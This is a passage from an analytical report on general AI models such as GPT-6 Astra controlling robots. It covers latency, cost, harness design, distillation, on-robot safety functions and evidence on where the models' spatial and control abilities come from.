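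Speed and cost are improving quickly. Between July and September 2026, the best rate rose 4.4-fold, from 12.4 to 54.4 subtasks an hour, and the lowest cost fell 6.2-fold, from $2.36 to $0.38 per subtask. Leet and colleagues estimate that the best rate doubled every 45 days and the lowest cost halved every 23 days. They call these estimates exploratory, and the estimates rest on only four record-setting versions for speed and three for cost.

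Different models also set the two records, Astra on ultrafast service and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so no customer can get both improvements at once. Opus 5.5 is a better example of what a customer gained. It was 2.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol, the record-holder in July, at about half the cost.

### Factory and household deadlines

徐 contrasts Astra's delays with a 37-second loading step on a BMW production line. Assembly Magazine confirms the number, but as a target for Figure's robots, which loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding machine. The other targets were to finish the whole task within 84 seconds, with a 99% success rate in each shift and no human interventions.

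Two calls of 18.56 seconds take 37.1 seconds, so Astra would miss the deadline after two decisions even if the robot moved instantly. Robocurve's fastest result, an average of 66 seconds per subtask, is also too slow.

A home robot has more time because it can work while its owner is out. If tidying a room takes 30 subtasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash would take about two hours and cost $11 at Robocurve's average rates. Astra on ultrafast service would take 33 minutes and cost $135. Many people could accept the two hours, but tidying one room every day with Gemini would cost about $4,000 a year.

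### Ways to reduce the waiting

The simplest remedy is to pay for faster service. In Robocurve's tests, ultrafast service let Astra complete 73% more subtasks an hour, but each subtask cost 2.7 times as much. An 18.56-second call would have to run 464 times faster to fit into a 40-millisecond step. Faster service can therefore speed up slow chores long before it lets a robot react quickly enough to catch a falling cup.

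#### Fewer calls and longer movements

A robot can also do more between calls to the model. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote a program that sent the arms 30 targets a second and enforced safety stops. Astra then supplied one to three seconds of movement at a time. The arms could move smoothly during each burst but had to wait for the next one. The researchers found that Astra had trouble with fine adjustments, such as changing the gripper's height to avoid a collision.

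Longer plans also give a model fewer chances to correct itself. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* tested Astra on RoboDojo, where it succeeded in 15.6% of attempts when it chose one movement per call. Making it choose four cut token use by 83% but lowered the success rate to 11.4%. Letting it choose between one and four movements each time raised the success rate to 20% and used 55% fewer tokens than one movement per call.

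*RoboICL* tests an additional check called Jev, which can approve reusing steps without another call to Astra. Over five attempts at the picking task, Jev reduced calls from 116 to 60. On the four layouts that Astra solved both with and without Jev, the total time fell from 61 minutes to 39, although on one of them the robot needed 103 steps with Jev, compared with 75 without it.

Lessons from earlier attempts can also save time. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) compared three ways of using Astra on EBench, a simulated benchmark. The median attempt took 36.7 minutes under direct control, 23.9 minutes when Astra could call on π0.5, and 14.3 minutes when Astra had a fixed set of lessons from earlier attempts. Using the lessons took more tokens than working with π0.5.

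#### Programs that check their own work

Programs can reduce the number of model calls while still letting the robot adjust its movements. Normally an agent calls a tool, sends the result to the model and waits for another decision. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) let Astra write short programs that could check a result and try again without another call. In one attempt to place a bowl, a single program replaced four calls. It calculated where the bowl should go, lowered and released it, and would have requested a new image only if the task was still unfinished.

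The team compared this method with ordinary tool calls on 700 simulated tasks, using the same Astra model and robot functions for both. The success rate rose from 63.1% with tool calls to 71.7% with the new method. On tasks that both methods solved, the average number of calls fell from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost fell from $1.63 to $0.74. The new method also reached a 51.6% success rate on RoboDojo with no trained policy controlling the robot.

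This looks like the most useful remedy available now, because it saves money and raises the success rate. It needs more testing on real robots, because programs that Astra finished in advance with ASPIRE mostly failed on a real arm. With Si and colleagues' method, though, Astra sees the results after each short program and can change its plan.

### Distilling a large model into a small one

Distillation could remove the large model from the control loop. A developer could have Astra perform thousands of tasks slowly, probably in simulation, and keep the successful attempts. The developer would then train a small model to produce the same movements from the same images, and run it on the robot. At $0.74 for each success, 10,000 successful attempts would cost about $7,400, not counting failures. The developer would pay this once, instead of paying for Astra every time the robot does a chore.

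Some evidence suggests that small models can learn part of the job. Si and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, slightly smaller than π0.7, to write robot programs. After practising on 45 tasks, it succeeded in 44.1% of new ones, up from 18.8%, and did better than an ordinary model almost seven times its size. However, it learned by trial and error, not by copying Astra. It also relied on ready-made robot functions, some of which used VLAs.

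Distillation also can't supply skills that the large model lacks. Astra could almost never make a robot hand keep turning a cylinder to follow a target, so it would produce few good examples for a smaller model to copy. The developer would also have to remove Astra's long pauses from the recordings, or the smaller model might learn to pause too.

#### Whether a distilled model is still general

Whether a small model derived from Astra counts as a general model depends on what it learns. A smaller version of Astra that could still write code and answer questions, in addition to controlling a robot, would be a general model. A small network trained only to turn camera images into movements would be a dedicated robot model, even if its training data came from Astra.

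If OpenAI is betting that general models will run robots themselves, a robot that depends on a distilled policy would count against that bet. OpenAI would still need people to train and test policies, perhaps separately for each type of robot. Robots also wouldn't improve as soon as a new version of Astra came out, because OpenAI would have to distil it first.

If the bet is that general models are the best source of robot skills, the same robot would count as a success, because Astra would have replaced many of the human demonstrations that companies such as Physical Intelligence and Generalist collect. OpenAI could also still avoid training a second large model for robots.

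OpenAI hasn't said which of these it means. If it still has in mind the layered design its September job adverts suggested, it is probably betting that general models will be the main source of skill, with smaller models or controllers handling the fast movements.

### What must stay on the robot

If the connection fails, a robot under Astra's direct control gets no new decisions. Williams writes that robots would therefore probably still need a small local model. A tabletop arm may be able to lower its load and stop. A humanoid has to keep its balance while it stops, and a robot frying an egg has to turn off the burner first.

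Functions such as balance, limits on joint movement and force, and the emergency stop need to stay on the robot even when the connection is good, because they have to work within milliseconds. In the tests of Astra on a real G1, the manufacturer's own controller handled the walking, and Astra only sent it commands for where to go. The robot turned, approached its target and stopped in all three trials.

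The robot's own software should also monitor strain and heat. In another test by the same team, Astra could not directly measure the load on a robot hand, and the finger joints stalled during repeated attempts to grasp an object. The only safeguard was a temperature limit that Astra had set for itself, and the hand reached it at 62°C. On a different robot, both attempts to collect flowers ended because the torso overheated.

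A company could avoid relying on the internet by running an open general model on local computers, as Jia and colleagues did with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The robot would still depend on the local network and on how quickly the model could reason.

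## Where the ability comes from

It is hard to predict whether later general models will get better at controlling robots without robot data, because it isn't clear how Astra learned to do it.

There are four main explanations. Astra may have learned from robot data during training, or it may be good at reasoning about space in general. It may succeed mostly by trying, looking at the result and correcting itself. Or much of the ability may come from the harness. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the ability is general spatial reasoning, later models should improve without robot data. If it comes from robot recordings, OpenAI will have to keep collecting them. If it comes mostly from the harness, progress depends on the engineers who connect models to robots, and other companies' models could benefit just as much.

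### What OpenAI has published

OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's training data, but it publishes a summary under the EU's AI Act. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data and states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. With only a summary, researchers can't search the data for recordings or descriptions of a particular benchmark.

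"Robot data" can also mean either text, such as robotics papers, manuals and code, or recordings that pair camera images with a robot's movements. Astra has almost certainly read such text, and its successors almost certainly will too. Dedicated robot models learn from the recordings. OpenAI has some of these from its San Francisco laboratory, and Gizchina's *OpenAI is Training Robots in Secret* describes the laboratory's goal as a massive library of "physical intelligence". But reports about the laboratory don't show that any of its recordings went into Astra, so researchers have to look for clues in how the model behaves.

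### Joint angles and target positions

A model that had learned to imitate robot recordings should be good at producing what many of them contain, such as joint angles and movements broken into small steps. *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao et al., 2026) tested this by giving GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 20 simulated RoboLab tasks.

The baseline copied the usual setup for π0.5. Astra, at medium reasoning effort, received two small camera images and supplied joint angles for 15 steps at a time. It succeeded in 43.3% of attempts, but in about 70% of cases it wrote code that used inverse kinematics to calculate the joint angles from a target position, rather than choosing them itself. When the team did not allow this, the success rate fell to 20.0%.

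The team ran a similar test on the path of the gripper. Astra either chose one target position and let software fill in the steps, or had to write out every step:

| What Astra produced | With the calculation or software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles | 43.3% | 20.0% |
| Changes in joint angles | 48.3% | 16.7% |
| Gripper movement, 8 steps | 58.3% | 40.0% |
| Gripper movement, 15 steps | 43.3% | 33.3% |

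Each figure comes from 60 attempts. The gap in the last row could be due to chance, but the gaps for joint angles are too large to be explained that way.

Astra also seemed poor at estimating how far an arm moves in a given time. It chose similar targets whether the arm had a few steps or many to reach them. It had trouble planning its next movement while the current one was still under way. A policy trained on robot recordings would normally learn this kind of timing.

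Wu and colleagues conclude that Astra's performance comes mainly from spatial perception, not from learned robot actions. The experiment is good evidence that Astra doesn't rely on memorised joint movements, but weaker evidence that it learned nothing from robot recordings, because some recordings, such as RT-2's, store the gripper's position instead of joint angles. A model trained on those could have the same strengths as Astra. Wu and colleagues accept that Astra may use some knowledge of robot actions when it picks a target. They add that it may do worse at joint angles partly because it has trouble generating the numbers.

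Anthropic's July tests also found that models did badly when they controlled individual joints. Berman and colleagues tested twelve models, usually with 35 trials per setting. For most tests of direct control, the researchers paused the simulator until the model replied, so slowness didn't count against it.

No model got a collapsed humanoid with 29 joints to stand up. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot with 12 joints balanced under direct control but could not get it to stand up. Several models did better when they wrote control programs in Python, which kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds. This would make sense if the models had learned about control mostly from text and code.

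The results with the robot arm are harder to explain. The models only had to specify how the gripper should move, not set joint angles. Each model made 200 attempts at kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and success rates still ranged from 0 to 5.5%, so a convenient way of giving commands was not enough.

### Seeing where things are

Those models were poor at judging position. Berman and colleagues gave them a cursor, a small red X on the gripper camera's image. The model could move the cursor and look up what object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the LIBERO tasks, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

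The team also replaced the camera images with written descriptions from another model. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were apparently using spatial information in the images that was missing from the descriptions. This suggests that spatial vision was already improving between generations before Astra.

Wu and colleagues tested how accurately Astra locates objects by asking for their three-dimensional positions. With larger images, the average error fell from 14.1 to 9.1 cm. The same change raised Astra's success rate on the robot tasks from 65.0% to 83.3%. In failed grasps, the gripper was 11 cm from the target on average, similar to Astra's errors in the position test.

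These results don't prove that better position estimates caused the improvement, since larger images also make it easier to notice a missed grasp. Position estimates also improved each time the team increased reasoning effort, but Astra completed slightly fewer tasks at high effort than at medium.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* describes a more direct test, in which researchers varied the information Astra had for judging depth. On four difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, with 40 attempts per condition, Astra succeeded 47.5% of the time with ordinary images and 67.5% with an exact depth map. When the researchers instead gave it the cameras' positions and lens properties, it succeeded 60.0% of the time.

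With only forty attempts, luck may explain some of these gains. The result for camera details is still interesting because those details don't include any distances, so Astra had to work out the geometry itself. Its depth estimates were off by an average of 1.9 to 3.8 cm in three examples where it wrote them down.

Depth maps made little difference in Anthropic's July tests. Astra may use them better than the models Anthropic tested, though the tasks and harnesses also differed.

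The touch experiments in the same study also suggest that the ability comes from general reasoning. On five tasks, Astra succeeded 14% of the time with camera images alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when it received the forces as numbers in text. A model with a lot of practice at reading touch sensors might not need the readings turned into text.

Good spatial perception doesn't always lead to good movement. The researchers also built a benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks are easy to understand but require precise alignment and a combination of turning and moving. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in only 11.1% of attempts.

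In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) also found that general models handle straight movements better than rotations. They suggest that the web contains less information about how objects and arms rotate. If they are right, more training on ordinary text and images might improve rotation only slowly.

### Correcting mistakes

An average error of 9 cm is much too large for picking up a cup in one attempt. Astra can still pick up the cup because it looks again as the gripper gets closer. In tests by Wu and colleagues, moving closer increased the share of estimates within 5 cm of the true position from 28% to 48%. Removing the wrist camera cut the success rate on robot tasks from 65% to 30%.

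*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) examined how often Astra corrects itself across 12 benchmarks. Astra had to write down what each action was meant to achieve, such as "close the gripper on the eraser". Astra, used again as a critic, then compared the images from before and after the action to decide whether it had worked.

Almost half of the successful attempts, 49.8%, included at least one failed action. Astra eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failed actions. Mistakes still made success less likely. Attempts without a failed action succeeded 75.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for those with one or two, though some of the difference is probably because harder tasks cause more mistakes.

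Astra recovered from most failed grasps, but from only about one in three alignment failures. It could try again after missing a cup, but retrying often didn't help when a plug was slightly out of line with its socket. About three in five failed grasps went wrong as the gripper closed, usually because it was slightly too far to one side or at the wrong depth.

The critic's judgments of whether an action had worked matched those of human reviewers 79% of the time. Agreement rose above 90% after the reviewers rechecked the disagreements and accepted many of Astra's answers, but seeing those answers may have influenced them.

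Du and colleagues also report that only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order. This figure may overstate how well Astra understood its tasks, because they counted only actions that contradicted Astra's own stated intention. If Astra meant to pick up the wrong cup and then did so, the mistake didn't count.

*MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra with 80 questions on each of three skills. Astra chose the right type of next action 60% of the time, correctly recognised whether an action had made progress 76% of the time, and correctly judged whether a step was complete 82.5% of the time. The answer choices differed, so the scores aren't fully comparable. Still, a model that recognises a bad result more reliably than it chooses a good action would benefit from frequent chances to look at the results of its actions.

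#### Mirrored cameras and reversed directions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether Astra could adjust when its usual sense of direction was wrong. They chose eight pickup scenes that it had already solved and changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Successes |
|---|---|
| Camera images upside down | 8 of 8 |
| Camera images mirrored left to right | 6 of 8 |
| No head camera | 6 of 8 |
| All position axes reversed | 4 of 8 |
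| Random error in every movement, 10 cm on average | 3 of 8 |
| Right wrist camera only | 3 of 8 |

In one attempt with reversed axes, Astra looked at the wrist image after its fourth move and noted that it had confused forward and back. It made several more corrections and picked up the scissors on its nineteenth call.

A model that had only memorised which movement goes with which image would probably struggle here. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a trained policy under the same conditions, and they ran only eight attempts per change. Astra also had a hint in the reversed-axes test, because its instructions listed the new limits for each axis, including negative heights.

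Feedback alone can't explain Astra's results either. In the RoboDojo tests, GPT-5.5 also received new images and a report of its position error after each move, but it almost always failed.

### What the harness adds

The harness can still make an enormous difference to the same model. Wu and colleagues improved theirs step by step on the 20 RoboLab tasks:

| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.3% |
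| Gripper positions, 8 steps at a time | 58.3% |
| Highest reasoning effort | 65.0% |
| Larger images | 83.3% |
| Several actions in one call when useful | 90.0% |
| Astra also refines actions proposed by a VLA | 96.7% |

The last figures are probably somewhat high because the team chose the changes using these same tasks. Across all 120 RoboLab tasks, Embo-Harness succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the best earlier system, which also used Astra. On a real arm, it succeeded in 15 of 20 trials, up from seven with the baseline.

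Most of the useful changes gave Astra a clearer view, more time to think or a better way to express a movement, rather than teaching it how to grasp. More detailed guidance, whether a separate planning step or a list of 12 reminders based on earlier failures, slightly lowered the success rate. The harness therefore seems mostly to let Astra use abilities it already has, although the final step adds a trained policy's skill.

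Swapping the model while keeping the harness also changes the results a lot. RoboDawn, built by Guo and colleagues, gives models short commands for moving, rotating, opening and closing the gripper. With one demonstration per task on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 14.4% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 43.2%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.2% and Astra 73.6%. In Li and colleagues' MotorMind, which uses no trained robot policy, replacing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with GPT-6 Sol raised the success rate on basic LIBERO-PRO tasks from 66.7% to 83.3%.

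These comparisons show that the model matters, but not why. A newer model may reason better about space, or it may have seen more robot data. Gemini's result makes it unlikely that OpenAI's laboratory recordings are the whole explanation, because Google presumably didn't have them. But Google has plenty of its own robot data, so robot data could still explain the results.

#### When a trained policy supplies the skill

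Berman and colleagues also let models review and correct each movement that MolmoAct, a VLA, suggested for the arm. Every model did much better this way than when it controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct did alone on the same 40 tasks. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overruled good suggestions too often.

The team then tried three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete. The strongest models helped with these, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. So in July the skill on familiar tasks came mostly from the trained policy, while the general model helped with tasks that policy could not handle.

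Three months later, *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reported that Astra, with no trained policy, succeeded 83.5% of the time on 40 LIBERO-Plus tasks. These tasks are variations on LIBERO, where the best model in July had succeeded 5.5% of the time under direct control. Astra also had camera details, a different harness and demonstrations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new model alone.

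### Why one demonstration can help or hurt

If Astra can learn a task from one example without retraining, it may not need much robot data in its original training. The evidence on this seems contradictory.

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra one successful example of each of 34 RoboDojo tasks, with the objects arranged differently from the test. They compared 340 attempts with earlier attempts at the same scenes, made without an example. The success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a written description.

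The drop with images might be chance. With images, the example turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If the example made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. With the written description, 18 attempts improved and 52 got worse, which is very unlikely to be luck. Neither version helped much with the 15 tasks that Astra had never solved in these scenes. Astra succeeded at them twice in 150 attempts with images and never with text.

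Guo and colleagues found the opposite. With RoboDawn, one demonstration raised Astra's success rate from 53.2% to 73.6% on RoboTwin 2.0 and from 35.7% to 47.2% on RoboDojo. Both teams used Astra on RoboDojo, so a difference in model or benchmark can't easily explain the conflicting results.

The way Guo and colleagues presented the demonstrations probably matters. Before showing Astra a recording, they rewrote it as commands that Astra itself could have given, and added the measured effect of each command and a short reason for it. An example might show that the robot lowered its gripper 5 cm because the gripper was directly above the cup. That reason still makes sense if the cup is somewhere else.

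Zhang and colleagues' image examples listed the gripper's positions in the original scene. If Astra copied those numbers, it would reach for where the cup used to be. The researchers suggest this as one possible cause. Another is that Astra may already understand the task but lack precision, in which case an example can't help much. They didn't test either explanation, and neither team tried the other's format.

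*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* compared several formats on five LIBERO-Plus tasks, with 50 attempts for each:

| What Astra saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last images only | 46% |
| Images from the whole demonstration | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Images and recorded movements | 82% |
| Images, recorded movements and written steps | 86% |

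A demonstration can help or hurt even when the model, tasks and harness stay the same. In one task, Astra kept trying to grasp a mug from above while the microwave door blocked its arm. After seeing recorded movements, it changed the angle of the arm and finished the task.

Format can't be the whole explanation, though. Images with recorded movements helped in this study, but a similar format used by Zhang and colleagues did not. Written steps also helped here, but a written description did the most harm on RoboDojo. In LIBERO-Plus, where some variations change only the lighting, background or wording, the demonstrations may have been closer to the test scenes. Copying a position from a demonstration would then do less harm.

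Most of the benefit of demonstrations came from the first one. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, RoboDawn's success rate rose from 47.0% without demonstrations to 62.2% with one and 65.4% with four, then fell to 62.7% with eight. The first demonstration may have clarified how to use the commands or how to approach the task.

RoboDawn's demonstrations are robot data, even though Astra reads them instead of training on them. In simulation, they came from scripted experts, and on real robots, the team's method relies on a person steering the arm. If later general models need one good example for each new kind of task, OpenAI would still need someone to record demonstrations, but far fewer than a company training a dedicated model would need.
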